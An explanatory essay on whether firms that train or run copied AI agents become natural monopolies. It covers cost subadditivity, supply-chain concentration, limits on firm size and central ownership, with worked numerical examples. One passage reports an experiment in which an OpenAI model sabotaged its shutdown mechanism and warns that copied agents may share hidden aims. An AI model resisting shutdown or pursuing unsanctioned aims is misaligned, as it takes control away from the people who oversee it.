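# Whether firms that run large numbers of copied AI agents become natural monopolies, and how they could be regulated

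## What a natural monopoly is and what changes when workers can be copied

A natural monopoly is a market in which one firm can meet all the demand at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. Water mains, railways, telephone lines and electric grids are the usual examples. In *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, Joskow (2007) credits John Stuart Mill with first using the term, in 1848, and American states began regulating prices on that basis later that century. According to McNish's law review article *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* (2025), nobody has identified a new technology as a natural monopoly since the 1930s. AI has brought the term back into use, partly because of what AI systems cost to build and partly because firms can now copy them to do work that people do.

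An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Suppose a firm has an agent that does an accountant's job, from the bookkeeping to the tax return, about as well as a good human accountant. The firm can run one copy or a million, provided it pays for the computing power. Even the best human accountant in a city runs out of hours and has to turn away clients, who go to somebody else, but the firm can run more copies to serve them. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs (2025)* raises the possibility that a single agent could therefore dominate a labour market in a way no human worker could, especially after gaining a large lead in reputation. But the theory of natural monopoly is about cost, and an unlimited supply of hours doesn't make a firm the cheapest supplier.

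### The cost condition

Write C(Q) for the total cost of producing a quantity Q. A market is a natural monopoly at that quantity if

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of splitting Q into two parts q₁ and q₂, and likewise for every split into three or more. Economists call a cost with this property subadditive. The economist William Baumol put the definition in these terms in 1977, and Joskow adds that the inequality has to hold over the whole range of demand in the market.

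Suppose a town uses 100 units of water. Laying the pipes costs 100 whatever the volume (a fixed cost), and each unit costs 1 to deliver (the marginal cost). One company can serve the town for 200. Two companies would each have to lay pipes, so they would spend 200 on pipes and 100 on delivery, or 300 in all, however they split the customers.

Economists generally favour a price equal to marginal cost, here 1, because then everyone who values a unit at more than it costs to deliver gets it. At that price the company takes in 100 but has spent 200. It would lose the same 100 at any volume, because each sale brings in only what that sale cost. At a price of 2 it breaks even, but a household that would have paid 1.50 for one more unit goes without. Competition doesn't solve this. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a factory able to make all the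 ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be wasteful, and competition would push both owners' prices down to marginal cost, so neither would recover what it spent on building.

With costs of this form, a second company always wastes 100, so the market is a natural monopoly at any size, regardless of how much that waste matters.

| Units demanded | Cost with one firm | Cost with two firms | Extra cost of the second firm |
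|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,200 | 1% |

In the last row, customers would probably gain more from having a choice of supplier than they would lose from the duplicated pipes. Joskow makes the general point that many industries have economies of scale yet lose little by having several firms. McNish goes further and says that almost all software would pass the old cost test, although most software products compete well enough because they differ. Goldstein and Salib emphasize the ratio of fixed cost to demand. Calling an industry a natural monopoly therefore tells readers little without that ratio.

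Falling average cost is the usual sign of a natural monopoly. In a market with a single product, it is sufficient but not necessary. In Joskow's example, making q units costs 1 + q², so average cost falls until the firm makes 1 unit and rises after that. If demand is 1.2 units, one firm can meet it for 2.44, even though its average cost is already rising. Two firms making 0.6 each would spend 2.72 in total. One firm remains cheaper until demand reaches √2, about 1.41 units. At 2 units, one firm would spend 5 and two firms would spend 4 in total. A firm can therefore be the cheapest way to serve the market even if its average cost rises as it grows, for instance because its managers lose track of what goes on.

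Testing for natural monopoly takes more steps when a firm makes several products, as an AI firm would if it took over many industries. Economies of scope exist when one firm makes both products more cheaply than two specialists, or C(q₁, q₂) < C(q₁, 0) + C(0, q₂). Subadditivity requires economies of scope, and they are sufficient if the average extra cost of each product also falls as the firm makes more of it. Economies of scale alone are not enough. Joskow borrows a formula from the economist William Sharkey, C = q₁ + q₂ + (q₁q₂)^(1/3), in which doubling both outputs less than doubles the cost. Yet a firm making 8 of each product spends 20, while two specialists spend 16 in total. In the case of agents, a model that can do both accounting and contract law saves the cost of training a second one. Some or all of that saving is lost if the broader model costs more to run on each task than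 two narrow models would.

### Entry and network effects

The cheapest supplier can still lose its customers to a rival. In 1982 Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig analyzed contestable markets, which rivals can enter and leave without loss. If the water company charged 2.50, a rival could charge 2.40, supply all 100 customers, collect 240 and spend 200. The water company expects this, so it charges only 2. The town then has a single supplier that makes no monopoly profit, even without a regulator.

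Pipes are different because their cost is sunk. Once they are in the ground, nobody can sell them for another use. If a rival lays a second set, the incumbent can cut its price to just above 1, since it has already spent the money on its own pipes and only delivery costs still matter. The rival expects this and stays away, so the incumbent can keep charging 2.50. Joskow calls contestability theory an "intellectual diversion" that was mainly useful for showing how much sunk costs matter. He concludes that the case for regulation requires both increasing returns and long-lived sunk costs that make up a large share of total costs. The cost of a training run is sunk as soon as the run ends, but whether it is long-lived depends on how soon other developers catch up. The chips are different, since their owner can put them to other work.

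Entry can break up even an efficient monopoly. In the earlier example, where C = 1 + q² and demand is 1.2 units, a lone firm has to charge about 2.03 to break even. An entrant can sell exactly 1 unit at 2.01 and make a small profit. The first firm then has 0.2 units left to sell at an average cost of 5.20, which few buyers will pay. Total cost has gone up, but no single price that covered the first firm's costs would have prevented the entry.

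Network effects are a separate route to dominance, and they come from the demand side. A telephone or a Facebook account becomes more valuable to each user as others join, whereas a household's water is no better when the neighbours have it too. With network effects, the market may tip toward one supplier even if a second supplier would add nothing to total cost. In the version that scholars propose for AI, users generate text and feedback, the developer trains on them, and the better model attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib point out that network effects alone don't produce a monopoly where customers can switch easily or use several products at once. Facebook grew while MySpace collapsed, and now shares its users' time with TikTok, X and Pinterest.

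The two routes can also occur together, as in the telephone network. An accounting agent with the best reputation might benefit similarly if clients choose it because other clients did.

### What copying changes

Every human accountant needs years of training. If training costs t and wages are w per accountant, N accountants cost N(t + w). Splitting them between two firms doesn't change that total, so the formula gives a single employer no cost advantage. With copied agents, the developer pays T once for training and then i to run each copy, for a total of T + iN. A water company's costs have the same form, with pipes in place of the training run. Running a trained model, called inference, uses computing power for every task, so the copies are cheap but not free.

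Scale helps a firm running AI agents more than it helps a water company. A larger water market only spreads the cost of the pipes over more customers, while a larger market for agents also makes it worth training a better model, which needs less computing power for each task. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* describes this effect in a short model with two assumptions: running twice as many copies gives twice the output, and a developer can trade training compute against inference compute at a steady rate while keeping output the same. Output is then proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c is the rate of the trade. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with considerable uncertainty. At c = 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output.

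This undercuts the reassuring result in the last row of the table. Under the same formula with c = 1, the plan that needs the least compute uses half of it for training at any market size, so the fixed cost grows with demand. Two developers who each serve half of the market need about 41% more compute in total than one developer would, however large the market gets. But Epoch AI notes that the trade works over a few orders of magnitude and that at some level more training stops helping with a given task. Beyond that level, costs again resemble the water company's. The model also ignores the fall in prices that so much extra output would cause.

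Copying also changes how improvements spread. When a human accountant finds a quicker way to reconcile two ledgers, her colleagues have to hear about it, believe it and practise it. A firm that improves its AI model can update every copy at once. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a loop in which agents generate training data as they work and the firm uses that data to improve them. They regard this loop as a possible source of falling marginal cost, and so of market concentration.

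People with a given skill are also in fixed supply, at least for some years, so a firm that wants many more of them has to raise their pay. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, describes a toy economy with six coders whose buyers want far more than six people can produce. Each coder earns 1.49, about six times what she could get elsewhere. A firm pays no such premium for an agent, because it can make another copy for the price of the compute. Using agents therefore removes the workers' bargaining power that helped keep a growing firm's costs up.

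Running a million copies still takes a lot of computing. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs a hundred times more compute to do its job well, the same chips can run only one hundredth as many. The accounting firm's advantage over human rivals therefore depends heavily on i, which comparisons with ordinary software tend to leave out.

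### Two markets

The formula T + iN describes the costs of the firm that trained the model. An accounting firm that rents the agent pays a price per task and has no training bill, so its costs rise in proportion to its work, and two such firms together spend what one would. Selling AI models could therefore be a natural monopoly while thousands of accounting firms rent the same agent and compete with each other, much as many breweries buy from one water company. Conversely, several developers might sell models of equal quality while one accounting firm outgrows the rest because it has better private data or has worked out how to make ten thousand copies cooperate. The two markets merge if the developer keeps its best agent to itself and goes into accounting.

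People often confuse the two claims and treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. McNish's advice to judge the asset or service, rather than the firm that owns it, helps avoid this. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to the market for general-purpose models, so it leaves open what happens among the firms that use them. Hadfield and Koh think AI might produce a few large firms working across many industries, but they caution that large firms don't necessarily have market power and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers.

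In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) argues that some AI applications may be natural monopolies because of high development and computing costs and strong network effects. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, extend the concern to the whole supply chain behind them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the firms that use the agents. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he expects copying to remove much of what keeps human firms small, but he gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right and doubts that it must end in one giant firm. Goldstein and Salib argue that the market for models will stay competitive, because other developers can match a leading model some months later at a fraction of the cost.

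They disagree mostly about facts. One question is whether a single firm can run all the agents more cheaply than two firms could, counting the cost of inference as well as training. Another is whether teams of copies escape the costs of coordination and supervision that limit human firms. In the model of Imas and colleagues, a single giant firm wins a large market only once agents' skill at working together passes a threshold. They also disagree about how long a leading firm can stay ahead.

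## The view that supplying AI models is a natural monopoly

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania starts from ordinary software, which can take years to write but costs almost nothing to copy and send over the internet. Machine learning adds a second large cost, the computing power for training, while answering each query afterwards costs comparatively little. Because the developer pays for training only once, the average cost per query falls as the number of queries grows. Narechania concludes that such systems seem "computationally subadditive", meaning that one supplier would need less computing than two.

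OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. Spread across a billion queries, that is about 10 cents per query, and across a hundred billion it is about 0.1 cents. If two developers each trained such a model and split the hundred billion queries evenly, each would spend about 0.2 cents per query on training. Running the model costs the same for every query, so as queries increase, the average total cost falls towards the running cost but never below it.

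*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the costs more finely for foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many uses. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, is a fixed cost. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to one kind of work, is a smaller fixed cost for each field. Running the model is the variable cost. This structure gives economies of scope as well as scale, since the same model can correct prose, plan a holiday or look for errors in code. If pre-training costs 100 and fine-tuning costs 5 per field, one developer can cover ten fields for 150, while ten specialists who each start from scratch would spend 1,050.

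The saving goes to whoever supplies the general model, but it doesn't give that supplier an advantage in every field. Korinek and Vipra note that a hospital adapting a model to its own work usually has the relevant records already. If the hospital can rent the general model, it pays for fine-tuning but not the 100.

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, adapts general criteria for a natural monopoly to the way developers make foundation models, then applies them to the market at the time. The criteria cover economies of scale and scope, sunk costs, network effects and whether the firms sell much the same product. Goldstein and Salib cite the study among the works that warn of monopolization.

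The criterion about similar products is easy to overlook. A second AI developer may sell a model that some customers prefer, in which case its spending on training isn't entirely wasted, as spending on a second set of water pipes would be. The study also treats inference computing as the less significant cost. That assumption was reasonable for chatbots answering short questions, but it is much less reliable for agents that work for hours on a task.

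### Whether duplication wastes enough to matter

Narechania concedes that software's fixed costs, though high compared with the cost of distributing it, may look trivial next to those of a power plant and an electric grid. Competition between software firms therefore wastes less than competition between utilities would, even where the software meets the definition of a natural monopoly. He also accepts that technology can end a natural monopoly, as trucks did for the railways and mobile phones did for the wired telephone network. He therefore limits his claim to machine-learning applications with especially high development and computing costs and especially strong network effects. In a later interview, which *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly* summarizes, he widened the prediction to include a natural oligopoly, in which the market has room for only a few firms.

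One answer to the concession, from Korinek and Vipra, is that the fixed costs won't stay small. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. As each new model costs more, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and they say it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

The number of developers the market can support depends on whether revenue, after the cost of running the models, grows faster than the cost of staying at the frontier. As an invented example, suppose customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $3 billion a year. Ten developers can then cover their costs. If the $30 billion doubles every year while the $3 billion triples, there is room for six developers after one year, four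 after two, two after three and only one after four. If the $30 billion quadruples every year instead, there is room for thirteen after one year, and the number keeps rising.

Neither trend can continue forever. Korinek and Vipra point out that no sector can permanently outgrow the economy, so growth in training costs should slow once those costs are a noticeable share of it. They add that advanced models might make the economy grow faster, which would delay that slowdown.

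The race also assumes that every developer has to keep up, but a developer can train a cheaper model and sell it for less. The argument for concentration is therefore strongest where customers insist on the best model available. The earlier version of the paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), claimed specifically that the most capable models will tend towards natural monopoly. For copied agents, demand for the best model depends largely on the job. A law firm may pay much more for an agent that loses fewer cases, while a firm that sorts invoices probably won't pay extra once an agent sorts them correctly.

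### What the leader gains from leading

The second step in Narechania's argument is that the first supplier in a market gains an advantage in data. It learns what real customers ask for before any competitor does, and it can train on that material, which is more recent and more relevant than anything a newcomer can collect from outside. It therefore enters the loop between users and data first.

Korinek and Vipra put less weight on this. They compare foundation models with digital platforms, whose markets tipped through economies of scale and scope, network effects, data loops and user inertia. One ChatGPT user gains little when another joins, so the direct network effect is small. User data helps, but it isn't the main source of better models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the lagging firm if each extra batch of data adds much less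 than the one before. A firm with ten million conversations may learn almost nothing from the next million, while its rival with one million is still learning quickly.

Inertia probably matters more. People tend to stay with the assistant they know, and a flat monthly subscription discourages them from paying for a second one. Switching is harder for a business that has built its routines around one supplier's agents than for someone who only asks a chatbot for recipes.

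Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop" that digital platforms lacked. Foundation models now do part of the programming for the next model, so a lab with better internal models can build their successor faster. Whether this widens the gap between labs depends on how quickly progress gets harder. Suppose each new model lets a lab work 10% faster. If the next improvement takes 5% more work, it arrives a little sooner than the last one, and the leader's advantage in capability grows. If it takes 20% more work, progress slows and the followers close in. If a model could improve itself without human help, Korinek and Vipra expect that the first lab to build one would pull ever further ahead of its competitors.

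Selling models and employing copied agents are most closely linked in this loop. The leading lab uses its own agents as research staff, and it can run as many copies as its chips allow without selling access to them. A lab could therefore extend its lead while its public prices were low and its market share was modest, so neither figure would be of much use in judging that lead.

### Concentration along the supply chain

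The cost argument concerns model developers, but they depend on other firms. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When they wrote, a question to ChatGPT went to OpenAI's GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The application layer looks more crowded, with new products appearing almost daily.

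The lower layers had few suppliers. Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for AI graphics chips, according to estimates Narechania and Sitaraman collected for 2022 and 2023. Only TSMC and Samsung could make chips with features as small as these require, and both needed machines that a single Dutch company, ASML, sells for up to $200 million each. In cloud computing, Amazon had over 30% of the market and Microsoft about 20%, with Google third. Data centres are expensive to build, and customers find it hard to switch providers. They may have to rewrite software and retrain staff, and some providers charge them to take their data out. Some businesses said that even a 20% discount wouldn't persuade them to move.

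Narechania and Sitaraman think the model layer also tends toward concentration. Training is expensive, and data is becoming more expensive as websites that once gave their text away begin to restrict it or charge for it. Firms may also buy companies to get data, as Google did when it paid $2.1 billion for the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit partly to collect health data. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that only a few foundation models can exist for each kind of application, and that perhaps only a few should, for efficiency.

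These market shares show that the markets are concentrated, but not that they are natural monopolies. ASML may be the only maker of its machines because no other firm has learned to build them, regardless of the shape of its cost curve. A dominant chip designer also does not by itself favour one model developer over another. If Nvidia overcharges all developers equally, their costs all rise and none gains an advantage over its rivals.

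A firm gains this advantage by owning several layers of the supply chain. Google designs its own AI chips, so it can avoid paying Nvidia's margin. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while building competing models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI. Further along the chain, OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors for a time. A developer that owned an accounting firm could give it a permanent lead by releasing each new agent to it a year before anyone else. Economists call the harm to the other accounting firms vertical foreclosure. It could extend a natural monopoly in models into markets whose costs would otherwise support hundreds of competitors.

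Integration has benefits too. Korinek and Vipra note that a merged firm adds only one markup, while two separate firms would each add their own, so customers may pay less. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's chips brought new competition to Nvidia, which had been close to a monopoly. The effect depends on whether the integrated firm keeps dealing fairly with outsiders.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that models anyone can download don't settle the matter either. A business that downloads one no longer depends on the model developer, but it still needs chips or a cloud provider to run it. Its dependence on these suppliers grows if it wants ten thousand agents working all day. Narechania and Sitaraman want regulators to borrow from utility law, for example by requiring suppliers to serve all customers on equal terms. The think tank CNAS (2026) still finds meaningful concentration in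 both infrastructure and models. It adds that vertical integration and circular financing deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it, may make this worse. It sees significant uncertainty about how the market for models will develop.

### Why a price war doesn't refute the argument

When Vipra and Korinek circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI had most of the market and a clear technical lead with GPT-4. By September 2024, 14 companies had passed the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard where people pick the better of two models' answers. The top models were close substitutes. Raters would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's, in second place, about 52% of the time, and to Meta's, in fifth, about 57%. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 18 months, and Meta gave its model away. Korinek and Vipra reported that prices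 barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists use the term Bertrand competition for firms undercutting one another in this way, down to marginal cost.

The market is still somewhat competitive. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that models have kept improving while prices have fallen, and that large technology companies face some competition from specialized developers. The OECD nonetheless considers the structure of AI markets a significant risk to competition.

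Korinek and Vipra agree that there would be little to worry about if competition stayed as fierce as it was in 2024, but they think it may not, because digital platforms went through the same phase. Many firms entered in the hope of monopoly profits and fought for years, losing a great deal of money. Eventually the losses became unsustainable, and one platform or a handful survived to collect those profits. In the Network Law Review, Schrepel and Pentland write that foundation models appear to compete for the market rather than in it, although they find that the feedback loops behind this are stronger for some types of model than for others.

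The arithmetic is the same as for the two water companies. Suppose two developers each spend $5 billion a year on training, customers buy 20 billion tasks a year, and each task costs 10 cents to run. If the developers undercut each other until the price is 10 cents, each loses its whole $5 billion. Investors may cover these losses for some years, but eventually one developer gives up. The survivor then serves all 20 billion tasks and needs 35 cents a task to break even. It can probably charge more than that, because newcomers stay out for fear that the price would drop back to 10 cents, as with the water pipes. The theory predicts very low prices while two firms share a market with room for one.

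They are also what a healthy market would produce if computing got cheaper, so the 92% fall doesn't show which account is right. A better test is whether developers' revenue covers training as well as running costs. Goldstein and Salib accept that the frontier companies were losing a lot of money, but attribute this mostly to spending on research and growth, and think earlier models probably paid for themselves. That is less reassuring if a developer that stops spending falls behind within months, because the next model is then a regular cost of staying in business.

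The same fact weakens the case for a lasting monopoly, however. A water company that outlasts its rival keeps pipes that will work for decades, but an AI developer in that position has a model that will soon be out of date, and it must pay to train a new one just as a newcomer must. Its protection from new competitors would then have to come from its customers' reluctance to switch, its research agents or its control of chips and cloud computing.

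Firms' exits and entries are stronger evidence than prices, and in 2024 that evidence was mixed. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI in return for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with the smaller firms Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the three smaller firms had realized that the market could support only a few developers. But xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in third place on the leaderboard within 17 months.

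## The view that copied agents remove the limits on firm size

The other claim about copied agents is that a firm employing them could outgrow its rivals. The claim doesn't depend on the cost of training a model. Its proponents think human firms stop growing largely because of the people in them, and that a firm staffed by copies would have far less reason to stop.

### Why one firm doesn't produce everything

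Economists in the 1930s described prices as directing people and materials to wherever they were worth most. Inside a firm, though, a worker changes departments because his employer tells him to. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because using markets is costly. A buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a contract for every purchase. An employer replaces many of those contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

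Coase asked why one big firm doesn't carry out all production, since if taking over one task saves money, taking over another might too. He suggested that each extra task may be harder to organize than the last, that an overstretched owner puts people and machines to the wrong uses, and that some workers want more pay to join a large firm because they prefer small ones. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more task inside costs as much as buying it from outside. Suppose buying any task costs $6 in searching and haggling, while organizing tasks inside costs 1 cent for the first, 2 cents for the second and so on. The firm then does 600 tasks itself and buys the rest.

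Coase was partly answering Frank Knight, who wrote in 1933 that the hope of monopoly profit gives firms a strong reason to expand without limit. Knight reasoned that if competition survives anyway, something equally strong must make firms less efficient as they grow. He doubted that economists could find general rules for how size affects efficiency.

Oliver Williamson, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the boundaries of firms, proposed one possible limit on firm size in a 1967 model: managers lose control as layers of management are added. Suppose each manager directs ten people, and instructions lose 10% of their value each time they are passed down a layer. Each front-line worker costs the firm $60,000 a year and would earn it $100,000 by doing exactly what top management intends. With four handovers, the firm has 10,000 front-line workers, each earning it about $66,000. A fifth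 handover would allow 100,000 workers, but each would earn the firm only about $59,000, so it would lose money on all of them.

Later writers have been more pessimistic about hierarchies. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) added changes in the quality of communication to Williamson's model in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, and conjectured that every hierarchy irreversibly loses control. Canbäck noted in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of a 2002 thesis, that no American business then had more than a million employees or more than ten layers of management.

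Staff also have aims of their own. *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (Foss, 2006) recounts a thought experiment that Williamson used to explain why a large firm can't easily get round this. In it, one big firm buys many small ones and intervenes only where that would bring a gain. If it could really behave this way, it should always do at least as well as the small firms did separately, and one firm would end up running the whole economy.

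*Google Tries Selective Intervention?* (Klein 2010) summarizes Williamson's answer, which is that senior managers can't credibly promise to leave junior ones alone. For example, a woman who sells her accounting practice to a conglomerate and stays on to run it might work less hard than she did as the owner, because she knows that head office may one day use her profits to cover another division's losses. Klein adds that not all economists accept this explanation.

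### What copying would change

Dwarkesh Patel imagines a firm in which AI does every job, including management, using Google as his example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on filtered reports. In Patel's version, copies of an AI chief executive replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. The copies could review every code change and answer every customer. They would share the original's judgement and aims, so the firm wouldn't need to watch them for shirking.

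Copied agents wouldn't have to communicate perfectly either. In the front-line worker example, cutting the loss at each handover from 10% to 1% would keep every worker profitable through fifty handovers, far more than any firm could need.

Patel also expects the central AI to absorb what millions of copies learn and then send out new copies that already know it. Today, a salesperson's knowledge of a customer mostly stays with that person. The AIs could share knowledge through written summaries, their internal signals or direct changes to their trained parameters. Patel predicts almost no miscommunication, though he concedes in a footnote that having to compress a thought into a few symbols may be useful because it forces the speaker to find the main point.

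A firm could copy a whole team that works well together, as well as its best individuals, and put copies of the team on a thousand projects. Patel, following the writer Gwern Branwen, observes that excellent companies don't reproduce themselves because they consist of particular people, who can't be copied. An automated accounting firm could enter insurance with the same managers and working habits that succeeded in accounting.

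The firm could buy more attention at the top. Patel thinks it would be worth it for Google to spend $100 billion a year running an AI chief executive that could simulate the results of many strategies before choosing one. That is $500,000 for each present employee, so this much attention would be expensive. Patel has 25% confidence in his overall picture, including this part.

Expertise is another bottleneck in human firms. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to pass only the hardest problems up to the few people who can solve them. A senior lawyer still has limited time, and she can't write down everything she knows. When engineers at Matsushita tried to build a bread-making machine in 1985, they compared X-rays of its loaves with X-rays of a baker's loaves and learned nothing they could use. AI models also contain knowledge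 that they can't explain, but a firm copies this knowledge whenever it copies a model's parameters, so it could use its best legal model on every case.

Hadfield and Koh find that many of the standard explanations for limited firm size seem to depend on human nature. People can tell each other only so much in an hour, and firms pay for supervision because most people dislike work. Developers could in principle train agents that never shirk. They also expect agents that are trained on data from their own work to keep improving long after a person would have stopped learning from more data. They contrast this with data used only for prediction, where each extra batch adds less.

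They warn, however, that developers can't be sure what aims training has given an agent. If it has picked up an aim of its own, every copy shares that aim, so the principal-agent problem returns and adding more copies doesn't reduce it. In a human firm, by contrast, honest bookkeepers might notice a dishonest one.

Agents may also make markets cheaper to use, which would tend to shrink firms. Coase noted that the telephone can enlarge firms by helping owners direct distant work, but shrinks them if it does more to help buyers deal with outside suppliers. The firm in the earlier example does 600 tasks itself. If agents halve the cost of organizing each task inside, it grows to 1,200 tasks. If they also halve the cost of buying a task outside, from $6 to $3, it returns to 600.

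Patel's argument therefore holds only if agents improve management more than they improve trade between firms. He expects this mainly because identical copies can communicate efficiently. But two firms renting the same model could put identical copies on both sides of a contract. Those copies would still work for different owners and have reasons to hide things from each other, which is probably a better argument for bringing work inside a firm.

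### A sudden shift to conglomerates

Falling organizing costs could change the economy abruptly. *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age* (Chen, Elliott and Koh, 2023) models the rise of internet conglomerates through acquisitions. Each firm holds some scarce capabilities, which make it competitive in the markets that value them. Firms can merge, split or acquire capabilities that no firm holds, and the industry settles once no such move would be profitable. The model gives upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest firm.

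Hadfield and Koh apply the model to AI. Agents would make it cheaper for one firm to maintain unrelated capabilities, and skills an agent learned in one trade would become useful in others. As these changes continue, the economy in the model shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that each work in many industries.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that any two capabilities earn $10 more when one firm holds both, and that each capability a firm adds costs it $11 to organize. Then no firm adds a second. If the cost falls to $9, a second capability earns an extra $10, a third earns $20 because it combines with both of the others, and a fourth earns $30. A small fall in cost therefore moves firms from not expanding at all to expanding continuously. The example assumes that the fortieth capability costs no more to organize than the second. Coase doubted that this was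 true of human firms.

### Copies that act as one body

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies with shared values could cooperate far more closely than ordinary workers. The copies he discussed were emulations, software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply the work done on a given computer several times over, but most people would refuse to live that way. Shulman calls a group of copies a superorganism if they accept it because they put the group's aims above their own survival.

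Competition would favour such groups. If employers can copy workers freely, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of the computers the workers run on. A group that gets slightly more work out of each computer can then outbid the others for computers. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could easily come to dominate an unregulated market.

Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from their improvements. A company that sells better emulations has to stop its customers from copying them, as software companies do now. Members of a superorganism would limit their own numbers without legal enforcement, because they share an interest in keeping the price of their work up.

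AI agents probably need less persuading than emulated people. Firms routinely start an agent for one task and end it afterwards, although Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Shulman's point about values applies more directly to AI agents. All copies of one saved version start with the same aims, so an owner could test that version extensively before copying it. To stop experience from changing those aims, he suggests deleting each copy after a limited time and starting again from the saved version.

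This is hard to reconcile with Patel's idea of merging what the copies learn. A firm that wipes its agents every evening keeps their aims stable but loses what they learned about its customers that day. If it merges everything they learned, it may also change their aims. Shulman suggests saving a new version after a copy has learned what a task requires, but the firm would then have to test every new version before trusting it.

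### When headquarters should own everything

Patel's chief executive would know everything its copies know. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask when it makes sense for someone with that much knowledge to own everything too. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can direct an economy efficiently, because people on the spot hold the necessary knowledge. For example, a shopkeeper may know which customer always wants peppermint ice cream.

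The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could be running cafés in a chain. Everyone makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they divide the proceeds, and each gets more if they could have done well without the others. A manager who owns her ovens could carry on alone if talks with headquarters failed, so she has a stronger reason to make the effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses that fallback, but her effort may be worth more because headquarters can coordinate the two cafés.

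Two numbers describe this trade-off. The gain from coordination, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort is when she and headquarters have both cafés to work with instead of only hers. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing. The manager's autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's value, from 0 to 1, that she could realize with her own café and without headquarters.

The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each one the average of what it adds across every order in which they could join. Two managers and a headquarters can join in six orders. A given manager arrives before headquarters in three of them, when she has only her own café, if she owns it. In one order she finds only headquarters there, and in two she arrives last, when ownership makes no difference. Measured against the value of her effort with headquarters and one café, the part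 of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6 if headquarters owns everything and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her café. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so meeting this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. Central ownership can also be better at a lower λ if headquarters' effort matters a lot. If each manager could realize 20% of her effort's value alone, λ has to be above 1.6 to meet the condition.

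The result reverses if a manager can't pass on what she knows. Headquarters could own the ovens but couldn't use them without her, so taking them away weakens her incentive and gains nothing. Local ownership is then better however valuable coordination might have been, which is Hayek's conclusion in the model's terms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to overturn this conclusion by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can store and analyze. Mrs. Fields Cookies was partly doing this by the 1980s, using a system at headquarters to direct when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples.

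Headquarters also has to take in all this data while there is time to act on it. In a chain of N cafés, let K be the number it can process. The other cafés get nothing from coordination, although their managers have still given up their fallback. If all managers are alike, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The threshold for a chain of ten cafés with α at 0.2 falls quickly as headquarters learns to process more of them:

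| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | λ must be above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

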